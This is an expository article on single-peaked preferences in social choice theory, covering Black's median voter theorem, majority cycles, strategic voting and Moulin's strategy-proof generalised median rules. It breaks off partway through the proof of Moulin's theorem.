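# Single-peaked and Euclidean preferences: the median voter theorem and strategic voting

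## Rankings, majority cycles and strategic votes

Voters have single-peaked preferences when the options lie along a line, such as tax rates, prices or political positions from left to right, and each voter has one favourite, her peak, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The idea belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. The Scottish economist Duncan Black introduced it in 1948 and proved that, when preferences are single-peaked, no other option can beat the middle voter's favourite in a majority vote. In 1980 the French economist Hervé Moulin identified the voting rules under which voters with such preferences cannot gain by misreporting them. Euclidean preferences, under which each voter prefers the nearer of two options, are a special case when voters and options are points on a line.

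Without a restriction on preferences such as single-peakedness, majority preferences can form a cycle, and voters can get a better outcome by misreporting their rankings. Either problem can arise with just three voters and three options.

### A majority cycle

Suppose each voter ranks the options from best to worst, with no ties. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. A voting rule takes a profile and selects one option, so it doesn't have to produce a collective ranking. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, contrasts this with the more ambitious task of building a complete collective ranking, which the economist Kenneth Arrow studied.

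One obvious way to settle on an option is to compare the options two at a time and let the majority decide each comparison. An option that beats every other option in these head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner. The name honours the Marquis de Condorcet, who pointed out in 1785 that there may be no such option. Here is the standard case:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
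| Middle | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, and voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c. Yet voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a majority cycle. Whichever option the group picks, there is another that two of the three voters prefer.

Each voter's own ranking is consistent, so the cycle arises only from combining the rankings. The cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes, because the option that enters last always wins. If the group first votes on a against b and then puts the winner up against c, c wins. If it starts with b against c, a wins, and if it starts with a against c, b wins.

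If each of the three voters drew one of the six possible rankings at random, the chance of a majority cycle would be 1 in 18 (12 of the 216 possible profiles). *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) cites several empirical studies which suggest that cycles are rare in real elections. These findings are a reason to look for patterns in preferences that would rule cycles out.

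### Strategic votes

Black assumed that voters are honest and that each "votes in accordance with his valuation" (quoted in Vlek's 2009 lecture slides, *Duncan Black*). A quarter of a century later, the American philosopher Allan Gibbard dropped that assumption. His paper *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) defines a strategic vote as one where a voter gets an outcome she prefers by misrepresenting her preferences.

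Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters. They use plurality rule, in which each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 will name a and voter 2 will name b. Voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If she honestly names c, there is a three-way tie and a wins, her worst result. If she names b instead, b wins, so she does better by not voting for her favourite.

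Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about strategic voting, even when a voter only settles for a compromise, as voter 3 does. Voters may desert a widely liked candidate just because they expect others to do the same, and afterwards nobody can tell from the ballots how popular that candidate was. Well-informed voters get more out of their votes than badly informed ones. Everybody also spends effort working out how to vote that they could have spent on something else.

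A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain in this way, whatever her true ranking and whatever the others report. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. This means that one fixed voter's favourite among the options that can win is chosen, whatever the others report.

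The 1973 theorem does not cover choices between only two options, where majority voting is strategy-proof because a vote against one's favourite can only help the other side. It also excludes rules that always select the same option, which are strategy-proof because votes do not affect the outcome. Rules that involve chance are left out too, but allowing chance helps little. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the analysis to lotteries. In Conitzer and Walsh's statement of the result, a strategy-proof rule of this kind must draw at random from a collection of simpler rules. Under each of these, either at most one voter's ballot counts or at most two options can win.

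Opportunities for strategic voting always exist somewhere. For elections with three options, Friedgut, Keller and colleagues proved that they also cannot be too rare under any rule that is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners. Under such a rule, a randomly chosen voter who misreports at random succeeds with non-negligible probability.

That leaves the other condition, that voters may hold any ranking at all. For many decisions it is much too generous.

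### Single-peaked preferences

If a parliament must choose an income tax rate of 20, 40 or 70 per cent, a member whose favourite is 20 will presumably rank 40 second and 70 last. Elkind and colleagues remark that it would be surprising if she ranked 70 second and 40 third. The same applies to housemates who have to agree on a thermostat setting. According to Vlek, Black had in mind numerical quantities such as the school-leaving age.

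The formal definition starts from an axis, which is a left-to-right order of the options. Write x < y when x lies to the left of y, and let p be the voter's peak. Her ranking is single-peaked on this axis if, for all options x and y,

she prefers x to y whenever p ≤ x < y or y < x ≤ p.

In words, if two options lie on the same side of her peak, she prefers the one closer to it. The definition doesn't restrict how she compares options on opposite sides. A housemate who likes 20 degrees best may prefer 19 to 22, or she may prefer 22 to 19 because she hates the cold more than the heat.

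A profile is single-peaked if there is one axis on which every voter's ranking is single-peaked. The condition is restrictive because all voters must share the same axis. Any single ranking is single-peaked on some axis, since we can place the alternatives from left to right in that voter's order of preference.

Two other tests come to the same thing, and they are often easier to apply.

- The no-valley test: for any three options x < y < z, the voter does not rank y below both x and z.
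- The interval test: for every k, the voter's top k options form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

The ranking 20, 70, 40 fails both conditions. The 40 per cent rate lies between the other two and comes last, which is a valley. The voter's top two options, 20 and 70, also skip the 40 between them.

Elkind and colleagues prove that the three conditions are equivalent by showing that each implies the next and the last implies the first. Suppose first that a voter's ranking is single-peaked but has a valley at y, so that she prefers both x and z to y, where x < y < z. The peak cannot be y, since she prefers other options to it. If the peak is to the left of y, then y lies between the peak and z, so she prefers y to z. If the peak is to the right of y, she prefers y to x by the same reasoning. Both cases contradict the valley, so a single-peaked ranking has no valley.

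Next, suppose that a ranking has no valley. If its top k options left a gap, some option outside the top k would lie between two of the top k, and the voter would rank it below both. That would be a valley, so the top k options leave no gap.

Finally, suppose a ranking passes the interval test, and let x lie between the peak p and some option y. The set of options that the voter ranks at least as high as y contains both p and y. This set has no gaps, so it also contains x. Hence she prefers x to y, as the definition requires.

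By the no-valley test, no axis fits all three voters in the majority cycle, because each of a, b and c came last in somebody's ranking. Whichever is in the middle of the axis, the voter who ranked it last has a valley there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example without this problem, in which three bears must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear ranks hot first, then warm, then cold. Mama bear ranks cold first, then warm, then hot. Baby bear ranks warm first, then hot, then cold. Like the voters in the cycle, they have three different favourites, but no bear ranks warm last, so the axis from cold to hot fits them all.

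Rational preferences need not be single-peaked. A politician might want either a small state with low taxes or a generous one with high taxes, and consider anything in between worse than both. Her ranking of 20, 70, 40 would be coherent. Nor can the organisers of a vote make preferences single-peaked by rejecting every ballot that has a valley. Conitzer and Walsh observe that this only forces voters like her to misreport their preferences.

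### How much the restriction excludes

With m options there are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), but only 2^(m−1) of them are single-peaked on a given axis. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, count them from the bottom up. The voter's last choice must be one of the two ends of the axis, since an option anywhere else would form a valley. Once that option is removed, her next-to-last choice must be one of the two ends of what remains. She has two possibilities at each of the m − 1 steps it takes to leave only the peak.

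| Options | All rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 |

A thermostat with five settings, from 18 to 22 degrees, allows 16 single-peaked rankings. Six have their peak at 20, four at 19, four at 21, and one at each extreme. A housemate who likes 18 best, for example, can only rank the settings from coldest to warmest. A voter's peak therefore narrows down her ranking considerably, but determines it fully only if the peak lies at an end of the axis.

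The chance that random rankings are single-peaked falls quickly as the number of voters grows. If five voters drew their rankings of five options at random, the chance that all five would be single-peaked on a given axis is (16/120)^5, or about 1 in 24,000. Even if the axis can be chosen to fit the rankings, the chance stays below 0.3 per cent, because there are only 60 axes to try (120 orders, each equivalent to its mirror image). Lackner and Lackner prove in general that random rankings are very unlikely to be single-peaked, and show that the chances are considerably better in models where voters resemble one another, for instance where rankings cluster closely around a common reference ranking. A single-peaked profile therefore almost always has a reason, such as voters all judging the options by the same quantity.

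### Dominant strategies and Nash equilibria

Honest voting can be safe in a stronger or a weaker sense. The stronger sense is that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that an honest report serves the voter at least as well as any other, whatever the other voters report. The weaker sense is that honest reports form a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no single voter gains by changing only her own (Nash, 1950, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*).

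In symbols, let u_i(r_i, r_−i) be voter i's satisfaction with the outcome when she reports r_i and the others report r_−i. Her report r_i\* is dominant if

u_i(r_i\*, r_−i) ≥ u_i(r_i, r_−i) for every r_i and every r_−i.

In a Nash equilibrium the inequality has to hold for every voter, but only against the reports that the others actually make.

The plurality election shows how far apart the two can be. Let us fill in the missing rankings:

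| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | c | b |
| Worst | c | a | a |

Suppose the votes are a, b and b, so that b wins. Voter 1 wants a to win but cannot change the result alone. Voter 2 already has her favourite. If voter 3 switched to a or c, a would win, which she would like less. Nobody gains by changing her vote, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But voter 3 has no dominant strategy, because her best vote depends on what the others do. If voter 2 had named c, voter 3 could have made c win by naming c too, whereas naming b would have produced a three-way tie and a victory for a.

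There are worse equilibria. If all three voters name a, then a wins, and no single voter can change that, because the other two votes are enough. This too is a Nash equilibrium, although two of the three voters rank a last. When every voter has a dominant strategy, the resulting set of reports is always a Nash equilibrium, but the existence of a Nash equilibrium is little evidence that voters will find it or like it. A voter with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what anybody else will do.

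Under a strategy-proof rule, honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every voter. Conitzer and Walsh point out that work in mechanism design, the study of how to construct rules for people who act strategically, often uses a weaker requirement. Honesty only has to be best on average, given what a voter believes about the others' preferences, so she may still regret it once she learns how they voted.

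The three rankings in the last table are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, but voter 3 could still gain by voting strategically. When preferences are single-peaked, some rules other than dictatorships are strategy-proof, but plurality is not one of them.

### Five voters and a number

To compare rules, suppose five voters must choose a number from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of a budget surplus to spend on roads. Their preferences are single-peaked on the number line, with peaks at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. Each voter reports one number, which need not be her peak, and a rule turns the five reports into a decision. The rule might, for example, select the middle report or take the arithmetic mean.

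The voters' peaks do not fully determine their preferences. The voter with peak 30 must prefer 40 to 50 and 20 to 10, but whether she prefers 20 to 45 depends on how much she minds overspending compared with underspending.

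## Black's theorem: the median peak beats every alternative

The middle peak of the five is 30, and a majority of voters prefers 30 to any other number. Black proved in 1948 that the middle peak always beats every alternative in this way when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. His paper, *On the Rationale of Group Decision-Making*, deals with a committee whose members propose several motions, such as different figures for the same quantity. The committee votes on the motions two at a time, and each member votes for the one she prefers. Black was looking for "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority" (quoted in Vlek), which is called a Condorcet winner. There can be at most one, since two such motions would each have to beat the other.

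Arrow found the same result independently and published it in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, where he defined single-peakedness by what amounts to the no-valley test. The book came to overshadow Black's work, and the two men disputed priority bitterly. Igersheim (2025), in *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, reconstructs the dispute from archives and describes how American scholars took up Black's cause from the 1960s on.

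### The proof

Let the number of voters n be odd, and order the voters by their peaks, so that p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_n. Voters who share a peak can go in any order. The median voter is number k = (n + 1)/2, with as many voters before her as after her. Her peak is M.

Take any option x to the right of M. Voters 1 to k have their peaks at M or to the left of it. For each of them, M either is her peak or lies between her peak and x, so she prefers M to x. There are (n + 1)/2 of these voters, which is more than half.

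Now take any option x to the left of M. Voters k to n have their peaks at M or to the right of it, so by the same reasoning they all prefer M to x. There are again (n + 1)/2 of them, so M beats x too. M therefore beats every other option.

The median voter belongs to both majorities. The other members of the majority change with the side on which the rival option lies, as the five voters show:

| Rival to 30 | Peaks of voters sure to prefer 30 | Peaks of voters sure to prefer the rival | Peaks of voters who could go either way |
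|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 70, 90 | none | 10, 20 |
| 20 | 30, 70, 90 | 10, 20 | none |
| 40 | 10, 20, 30 | 70, 90 | none |
| 80 | 10, 20, 30 | 90 | 70 |
| 100 | 10, 20, 30 | none | 70, 90 |

Position 30 wins 3 to 2 against both 20 and 40. Against 80, the voter with peak 70 could prefer either position, but her choice affects only the margin, because 30 already has three votes. The peaks alone therefore determine the winner.

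How far the other peaks are from 30 makes no difference either. If the highest peak moved from 90 to 31, the median would still be 30. The arithmetic mean of the original peaks is 44, which loses to 30 by 3 votes to 2. Strength of feeling also has no effect, so the voters at 70 and 90 lose even if they care about roads far more than the other three do.

In the majority cycle, the person who set the order of the votes could decide the outcome. Here she can't if 30 is among the motions, because 30 wins the vote in which it is introduced and every later one. She could still influence the result by keeping 30 off the list. If the only motions were 20 and 45, the voters at 10 and 20 would vote for 20, those at 70 and 90 would vote for 45, and the voter at 30 would decide between them.

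### An even number of voters

Suppose a sixth voter with peak 60 joins the group. The two middle peaks are now 30 and 60, and a vote between them is tied at 3 to 3. Any other two options from 30 to 60 also tie, because the three voters with lower peaks prefer the smaller number and the three with higher peaks prefer the larger.

Let n be even and let L and R be the two middle peaks, p_(n/2) and p_(n/2+1). Any option x from L to R gets the votes of voters 1 to n/2 against an option further right, and the votes of the other half against an option further left. Half the votes are enough to avoid defeat, so x is unbeaten. Any option to the right of R loses to R, because voters 1 to n/2 + 1 all prefer R. Likewise, any option to the left of L loses to L. The unbeaten options are therefore exactly those from L to R. If L and R coincide, there is a single winner, as with an odd number of voters.

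An option can be unbeaten without being anybody's favourite. Elkind and colleagues give an example with the axis a, b, c, d, e and six voters whose peaks are a, a, b, d, d and e. The unbeaten options are b, c and d, although no voter likes c best. In *Models in Political Economy*, a textbook draft, Osborne (2025) states a version of the theorem in which only the two middle peaks are unbeaten, which overlooks options like c.

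Black left the tie to the committee's chair. If the chair is one of the six voters and has a second vote to break ties, her peak in effect counts twice, which gives seven peaks and a single median. If her peak is 10, 20 or 30, the outcome is 30, and if it is 60, 70 or 90, the outcome is 60. A chair from outside the group with a peak of 45 could get 45. No chair could get 80, because 80 loses to 60 outright.

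### Why majorities cannot cycle

A group can have a Condorcet winner and still have a majority cycle among the remaining options. Single-peaked preferences also rule out such cycles. The proof relies on the fact that any two majorities share at least one voter, since each contains more than half of the voters.

Suppose there were a cycle among three options, and let y be the one that lies between the other two on the axis. Let x be the option that beats y. The third option, z, must then beat x. Some voter belongs to both the majority that prefers x to y and the majority that prefers z to x, so she ranks z first, x second and y last. But y is in the middle, so her ranking has a valley, which contradicts single-peakedness.

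Longer cycles are also impossible when the number of voters is odd, because every pairwise vote then has a winner. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three options, and let a, b and c be three consecutive ones, so that a beats b and b beats c. If c beats a, these three form a shorter cycle. If a beats c, dropping b leaves a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest, so the shortest cycle cannot have more than three options.

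Majority voting therefore ranks all the options without contradiction, and applying Black's theorem repeatedly gives the ranking. The median peak comes first, the median of the voters' favourites among the remaining options comes second, and so on. Deleting an option never creates a valley in a voter's preferences, so the theorem applies at every step.

A committee therefore doesn't need to vote on every pair of motions. Ten motions make 45 pairs, but nine votes are enough to find the Condorcet winner if the winner of each vote faces the next motion. If the members agree on the axis and are willing to name their favourites, they can find the Condorcet winner without any pairwise votes.

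When the number of voters is even, two options can each tie with a third without tying with each other. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, two voters rank b first, a second and c last, and two rank c first, b second and a last. These preferences are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. Options a and b each tie with c, but all four voters prefer b to a. Still, single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle in which each option beats the next by a strict majority.

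### A ranking that no voter holds

It is tempting to conclude that the group behaves as if it were the median voter. This is right about the top choice but can be wrong about the rest of the ranking, as Elkind and colleagues show with three voters and the axis a, b, c, d:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | b |
| Third | c | d | a |
| Worst | d | a | d |

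The median peak is b, which beats a and c by 2 votes to 1 and d by 3 votes to none. With b removed, the voters' favourites are a, c and c, so c comes second. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to d, so a comes third. The majority ranking is b, c, a, d, which no voter has.

Voter 2 is the median voter, but she is in the minority when the choice is between a and d. If b and c were unaffordable, predicting the committee's decision from her preferences would give the wrong answer. The median voter's ranking always matches the majority's under a different condition, single-crossing preferences, which holds when the voters can be lined up so that the preferred option in every pair switches at most once along the line.

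When voters' preferences are single-peaked, the majority ranking is single-peaked on the same axis, so it is a ranking that a voter could have held. Of any two options to the right of the median peak, the median voter and everyone to her left prefer the nearer one, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies on the left. Such a committee therefore never ranks a compromise below both extremes.

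### What the theorem assumes

Black's theorem requires that all the options lie on one axis and that all the voters judge them by it. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) notes that the conclusion does not extend to elections where candidates differ in more than one dimension.

Even on a single axis, one voter whose preferences have a valley can cause a cycle. This happens if the politician who ranks tax rates 20, 70, 40 sits on a committee with two colleagues whose rankings, 70, 40, 20 and 40, 20, 70, are both single-peaked. The committee prefers 20 to 70, 70 to 40, and 40 to 20, each by 2 votes to 1. On a larger committee, a single voter like her would matter only in close votes.

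The theorem can also fail when voters are indifferent between alternatives. Suppose two voters want to spend nothing on a project and consider a small budget and a large one equally bad. One voter ranks the small budget first and the large one second, and two rank the large budget first and the small one second. The median favourite is the small budget. But if the first two voters abstain between small and large, large wins by 2 votes to 1. It also beats spending nothing by 3 votes to 2, so the large budget is the Condorcet winner. For the theorem to hold as stated, preferences must fall strictly on each side of the peak.

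A voter may instead be equally happy with a range of best options, such as 20 to 30, provided that her preferences fall strictly as options move away from that range. Osborne cites a result by the mathematician Peter Fishburn for this case. If both ends of each of the n voters' ranges are sorted into one list of 2n numbers, the unbeaten options are those from the nth number to the next one.

The theorem concerns votes between two options at a time, and other voting rules may not select the median peak. Suppose nine voters have single-peaked preferences, and four like a left-wing candidate best, two a centrist and three a right-wing candidate. The centrist is the median peak and beats the left-wing candidate by 5 votes to 4 and the right-wing candidate by 6 to 3. But the centrist comes last under plurality rule if everyone votes honestly.

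The Borda rule, under which a voter gives more points to an option the higher she ranks it, can also fail to select the median peak. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The median peak is a, which is also the majority's favourite. With two points for a first place and one for a second, a gets 6 points and b gets 7, so b wins.

Finally, the theorem takes honest votes for granted. Whether a voter could gain by misreporting is a separate question.

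### Two candidates who both choose the median

Many people use the name "median voter theorem" for a different claim, that two candidates in an election will both adopt the median voter's position. The economist Harold Hotelling described a similar tendency among competing businesses in 1929, and Anthony Downs applied the idea to political parties in 1957. Unlike Black's theorem, which identifies the winner among given options, the Hotelling–Downs claim predicts which options candidates will offer, so it needs assumptions about candidates as well as voters.

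In the simplest version, two candidates care only about winning, know where the median peak is and can take any position. Everybody votes, and voters care only about the candidates' positions. With our five voters, a candidate at 30 beats an opponent anywhere else. If both stand at 30, they have equal chances, and either would lose by moving away. If at least one stands elsewhere, a candidate who is losing or tying can do better by moving to 30. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to stand at 30.

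Osborne works out what happens when some of these assumptions change:

| What the candidates want | Do they know the median? | Equilibrium positions |
|---|---|---|
| Only to win | Yes | Both at the median |
| Only to win | No | Both at the middle of the probability distribution for the median |
| A policy they like | Yes | Both at the median is an equilibrium |
| A policy they like | No | Different positions |

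A candidate who cares about policy gains nothing by losing with her favourite platform, so she too may move to the median when its position is known. When its position is uncertain, she can move some way from the expected median towards her own favourite, accepting a somewhat lower chance of winning in return for a better policy if she wins.

The number of candidates matters too. Osborne finds that if many politicians can choose whether to run and voters vote honestly, there is no equilibrium for most distributions of voters' favourites. In models where the candidates are citizens with their own policy preferences, two of them may run on platforms on opposite sides of the median and equally far from it.

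The fact that two parties stay far apart is not evidence against Black's theorem, because the voters may still have single-peaked preferences, and a proposal at the median might beat both platforms if anyone put it forward.

### From a line to a tree

Some sets of options almost fit on a line. Suppose a district wants to build a clinic on one of three roads that meet at a crossroads. Along any one route, residents want the clinic close to home, but no left-to-right order covers all three roads. Political parties can be hard to order too. Elkind and colleagues point out that it is hard to say whether an environmental party is further left than a women's rights party, even if the order of the more moderate parties is clear.

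In 1982 the economist Gabrielle Demange extended single-peakedness from lines to trees. A tree is a connected network without loops, and a line is a tree without branches. Each option is a point in the tree, and exactly one path connects any two points. A voter's preferences are single-peaked on the tree if she prefers a to b whenever a lies on the path from her peak to b.

Trees allow many more rankings than lines. With four options arranged around a central one, a voter may hold any ranking that puts the centre first or second. That makes 48 of the 120 possible rankings, compared with 16 on a line.

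Demange proved that a Condorcet winner still exists when the number of voters is odd. From any option, we can move to a neighbouring one that beats it, if there is one, and repeat. This walk can't turn back, because the previous option has just lost, and it can't go round in a circle, because a tree has no loops. So it ends at some option c that beats all its neighbours.

It remains to show that c also beats every option d further away. Let x be the neighbour of c on the path to d. A majority prefers c to x. Each voter in that majority must also prefer x to d, or she would have a valley at x. She therefore prefers c to d, so c beats d.

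The rest of the majority ranking is less secure. Suppose three committee members all want the clinic at the crossroads, x, but disagree about the villages a, b and c on the three roads:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | x | x |
| Second | a | b | c |
| Third | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

All three rankings are single-peaked on the tree, and x is the unanimous choice. But the villages form a majority cycle, so the committee faces Condorcet's problem again if the land at the crossroads is not for sale.

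The same example works on any tree that is not a line, because such a tree has a point with at least three neighbours. Lines are therefore the only trees that exclude cycles. *The single-crossing property on a tree* (2014) contrasts this with single-crossing preferences, which guarantee consistent majorities even when the voters form a tree instead of a line.

Demange also proved that if any other ranking is added to the set of all rankings that are single-peaked on a given tree, some group of voters with rankings from the enlarged set will have no Condorcet winner. The politician with the valley at 40 is an example of this on a line.

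Arranging the options in a loop causes more trouble than arranging them in branches. If people have to choose an hour for a daily event, the options form a circle, since midnight is next to both 11 pm and 1 am. Preferences are single-peaked on a circle if each voter's preferences are single-peaked once we cut the circle open at some point, which may differ from voter to voter. The original majority cycle among a, b and c satisfies this condition. According to Elkind and colleagues, Peters and Lackner proved in 2020 that every possible pattern of majority preferences can arise this way, so single-peakedness on a circle places no restriction on majorities.

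### What singles out single-peaked preferences

Other conditions besides single-peakedness also prevent majority cycles. Suppose a town has to put a polluting factory somewhere along a road, and every resident has a worst location and likes the others better the further they are from it. These preferences are the reverse of single-peaked ones. They cannot produce a majority cycle, but only the two ends of the road can be anybody's favourite.

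Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, asks what distinguishes single-peaked preferences from other kinds of preferences. He considers sets of rankings that never produce a majority cycle when any odd number of voters each pick a ranking from the set, and adds three requirements.

- Every option comes first in at least one ranking.
- The set contains two rankings that are exact opposites.
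- One can get from any ranking in the set to any other by swapping two adjacent options at a time, without leaving the set on the way.

Puppe proves that any set that meets these requirements contains only rankings that are single-peaked on the same axis. Either of the two opposite rankings gives the axis. If the set is also as large as it can be without allowing cycles, it contains every ranking that is single-peaked on that axis.

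The full set of single-peaked rankings meets all three requirements. For the axis a, b, c, it contains four rankings, connected by a chain of swaps: a b c, then b a c, then b c a, then c b a. The first and last rankings are opposites, and each option comes first at least once.

Larger sets of rankings can also exclude cycles. With four options, the largest such set has 9 rankings, compared with 8 single-peaked ones. The figures are 20 and 16 for five options, and 45 and 32 for six. Puppe notes that some sets of these sizes contain opposite rankings and allow the step-by-step swaps. By his theorem, they must fail the remaining requirement, so each has some option that no voter may rank first. The few extra rankings hardly justify this restriction, since few elections could rule out in advance that anyone will like a particular candidate best.

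The other two requirements are more open to dispute. A real electorate may not include two people with exactly opposite rankings, and Puppe gives an example with four options where a set of rankings without such a pair rules out cycles but is not single-peaked. The swapping requirement is the most technical of the three, but he shows that it can be weakened to require only a single chain of swaps between the two opposite rankings.

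Puppe calls the result a "conditional defense of single-peakedness". He argues that someone who wants to guarantee consistent majorities, whatever rankings the voters draw from the set, has good reason to assume single-peaked preferences. The result gives no reason to think that voters actually have such preferences, and he describes the evidence on that as mixed. He adds that doubts about single-peakedness in a particular setting therefore become doubts about whether consistent majorities exist there. This goes too far for any single election, because there is no majority cycle if more than half of the voters share the same ranking, whatever the others prefer.

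## Moulin's theorem: the rules that no voter can manipulate

Under the median rule, each of the five voters reports a number, and the middle number becomes the decision. If every voter reports her peak, the outcome is 30. The voter with peak 20 would like a lower number, but reporting 10 or 0 does not help her, because 30 is still in the middle. She can change the outcome only by reporting a number above 30, which moves the median further from her peak. If she reports 80, for example, the five reports are 10, 30, 70, 80 and 90, and the outcome is 70.

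Let m be the outcome when a voter honestly reports her peak p. If p = m, she already has her favourite. If p < m, any other report up to m leaves the outcome at m, and a report above m either leaves it there or raises it. She prefers m to everything on its right, so she gains nothing. If p > m, the same argument holds with left and right exchanged. This is true for every voter, whatever the other four report, so honesty is a dominant strategy and the median rule is strategy-proof.

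Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits Black with this observation as well as with the median voter theorem. Vlek's summary of Black's paper supports this, listing among the theorem's consequences that neither a voter nor a group can get a motion they prefer adopted by voting differently. In Vlek's reading, though, Black wanted a quick way to find the winner and was not comparing voting rules. Moulin compared them in 1980 and identified all the rules based on voters' peaks that share this property of the median.

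### Adding phantom votes

Moulin's rules work like the median rule, except that the clerk adds phantom votes, which are fixed values she sets in advance and counts along with the real votes. With five voters and four phantom votes, she announces the middle of nine numbers.

The theorem concerns rules that are also anonymous and Pareto efficient. A rule is anonymous if it ignores who cast which vote. It is Pareto efficient if it never picks an outcome when another option is better for every voter. On a line, this means the outcome lies between the lowest and the highest peak. Spending 95 would be inefficient for our five voters, because they all prefer 90. Spending 44 is efficient, since any change would make somebody worse off.

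Moulin proved the following for n voters who may have any single-peaked preferences on a fixed axis. A rule is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof if and only if there are n − 1 phantom votes a_1, …, a_(n−1) such that the outcome is always

med(p_1, …, p_n, a_1, …, a_(n−1)),

where med stands for the median and p_1, …, p_n are the reported peaks. There are 2n − 1 numbers in the list, which is odd, so there is always a middle one. Rules of this form are generalised median rules.

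Here are four of them, applied to the peaks 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90:

| Phantom votes | Outcome | Real votes needed to raise spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | 3 at every level |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 5 at every level |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 1 up to 50, then 5 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | 1 up to 20, 2 up to 40, 3 up to 60, 4 up to 80, then 5 |

The last column follows from the definition of the median. The outcome is at least x exactly when at least five of the nine numbers are x or more. Each phantom vote at x or above therefore reduces by one the number of real votes needed at x or above.

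In the first rule the phantom votes cancel each other out, which leaves the ordinary median rule. If all four phantom votes are at 0, the outcome is the lowest peak, so every voter can veto any increase. A group might want this if its members pay the money themselves.

Four phantom votes at 50 make 50 the status quo. The group leaves it only if all five peaks are on the same side of 50, and then moves to the nearest peak. Our voters disagree about the direction, so they stay at 50, although nobody likes 50 best and a majority prefers 30 to 50. Evenly spaced phantom votes make each further increase harder to win than the one before. The two voters with high peaks can raise spending to 40, but they would need a third to raise it any higher.

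When the number of voters is even, the number of phantom votes is odd, and one of them can break the tie between the two middle peaks. If the voters' peaks are 10, 20, 30, 60, 70 and 90 and the phantom votes are 0, 0, 45, 100 and 100, the median of all eleven is 45. Black's committee would get the same result with an outside chair whose peak is 45.

Legislatures do not usually count phantom votes, but Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, show that a series of yes-or-no votes can produce the same outcomes. The members start from the lowest option and vote on one increase after another until an increase fails. If the required majority grows as they go up, this procedure is equivalent to adding phantom votes. Honest voting at every step is then an equilibrium, whatever the members' preferences. This guarantee is slightly weaker than a dominant strategy because it relies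 on the other members voting honestly too.

Some American states have rules of this kind. Gershkov and colleagues report that Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by a simple majority. Larger increases, up to 5 per cent, need three quarters of the votes, and anything above that needs a referendum. A Florida county that levies a tax for its public hospital needs a two-thirds majority of its governing body to set a rate of up to 110 per cent of a legal baseline, and a three-quarters majority or a referendum to go higher.

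### Why no other rule works

Generalised median rules have all three properties. No voter can manipulate them, because a phantom vote acts like a voter who never changes her report, so the argument for the median rule applies unchanged. They are anonymous because a median does not depend on the order in which the numbers are listed. They are efficient because at least one real peak is at or below the outcome and at least one is at or above it. This follows because the median is the nth of 2n − 1 numbers, and only n − 1 of these are phantom votes.

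The harder part is to show that there are no others. The proof starts with any anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rule on the axis from 0 to 100, and assumes for now that the rule depends only on the voters' peaks. It then reconstructs the phantom votes from the rule's outcomes when each voter's peak is at either 0 or 100.

When the other reports are fixed, a voter can reach some set of outcomes by varying her own report. Under the median rule, for instance, the voter with peak 20 can reach any outcome from 30 to 70, because the other reports are 10, 30, 70 and 90. Since the rule is strategy-proof, an honest report must give her the best outcome in her set.

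The set of outcomes a voter can reach cannot have a gap. If she could reach x and z but nothing between them, and her peak lay in the gap, she might prefer either one, and an honest report must get her the one she prefers. But the rule depends only on her peak, which is the same in both cases, so it would sometimes give her the wrong one. The set must also include its endpoints, because otherwise a voter with her peak at a missing endpoint could always get a little closer by misreporting.

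Each voter therefore faces an interval from a lowest outcome l to a highest outcome h, and gets the point in it nearest to her peak p, which is med(p, l, h). She gets l if she reports 0 and h if she reports 100.

It follows that raising a report never lowers the outcome. It also follows that a voter whose report is below the outcome could exaggerate by reporting 0 without changing the outcome, because it must be l in both cases. Likewise, a voter whose report is above the outcome could report 100 with no effect.

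Let c_k be the outcome when k voters report 100 and the other n − k report 0. Anonymity ensures that only the number k matters. Since raising a report never lowers the outcome, c_0 ≤ c_1 ≤ … ≤ c_n. Efficiency requires c_0 = 0 and c_n = 100, because the voters are unanimous in those two cases. The remaining n − 1 numbers, c_1 to c_(n−1), are the phantom votes.

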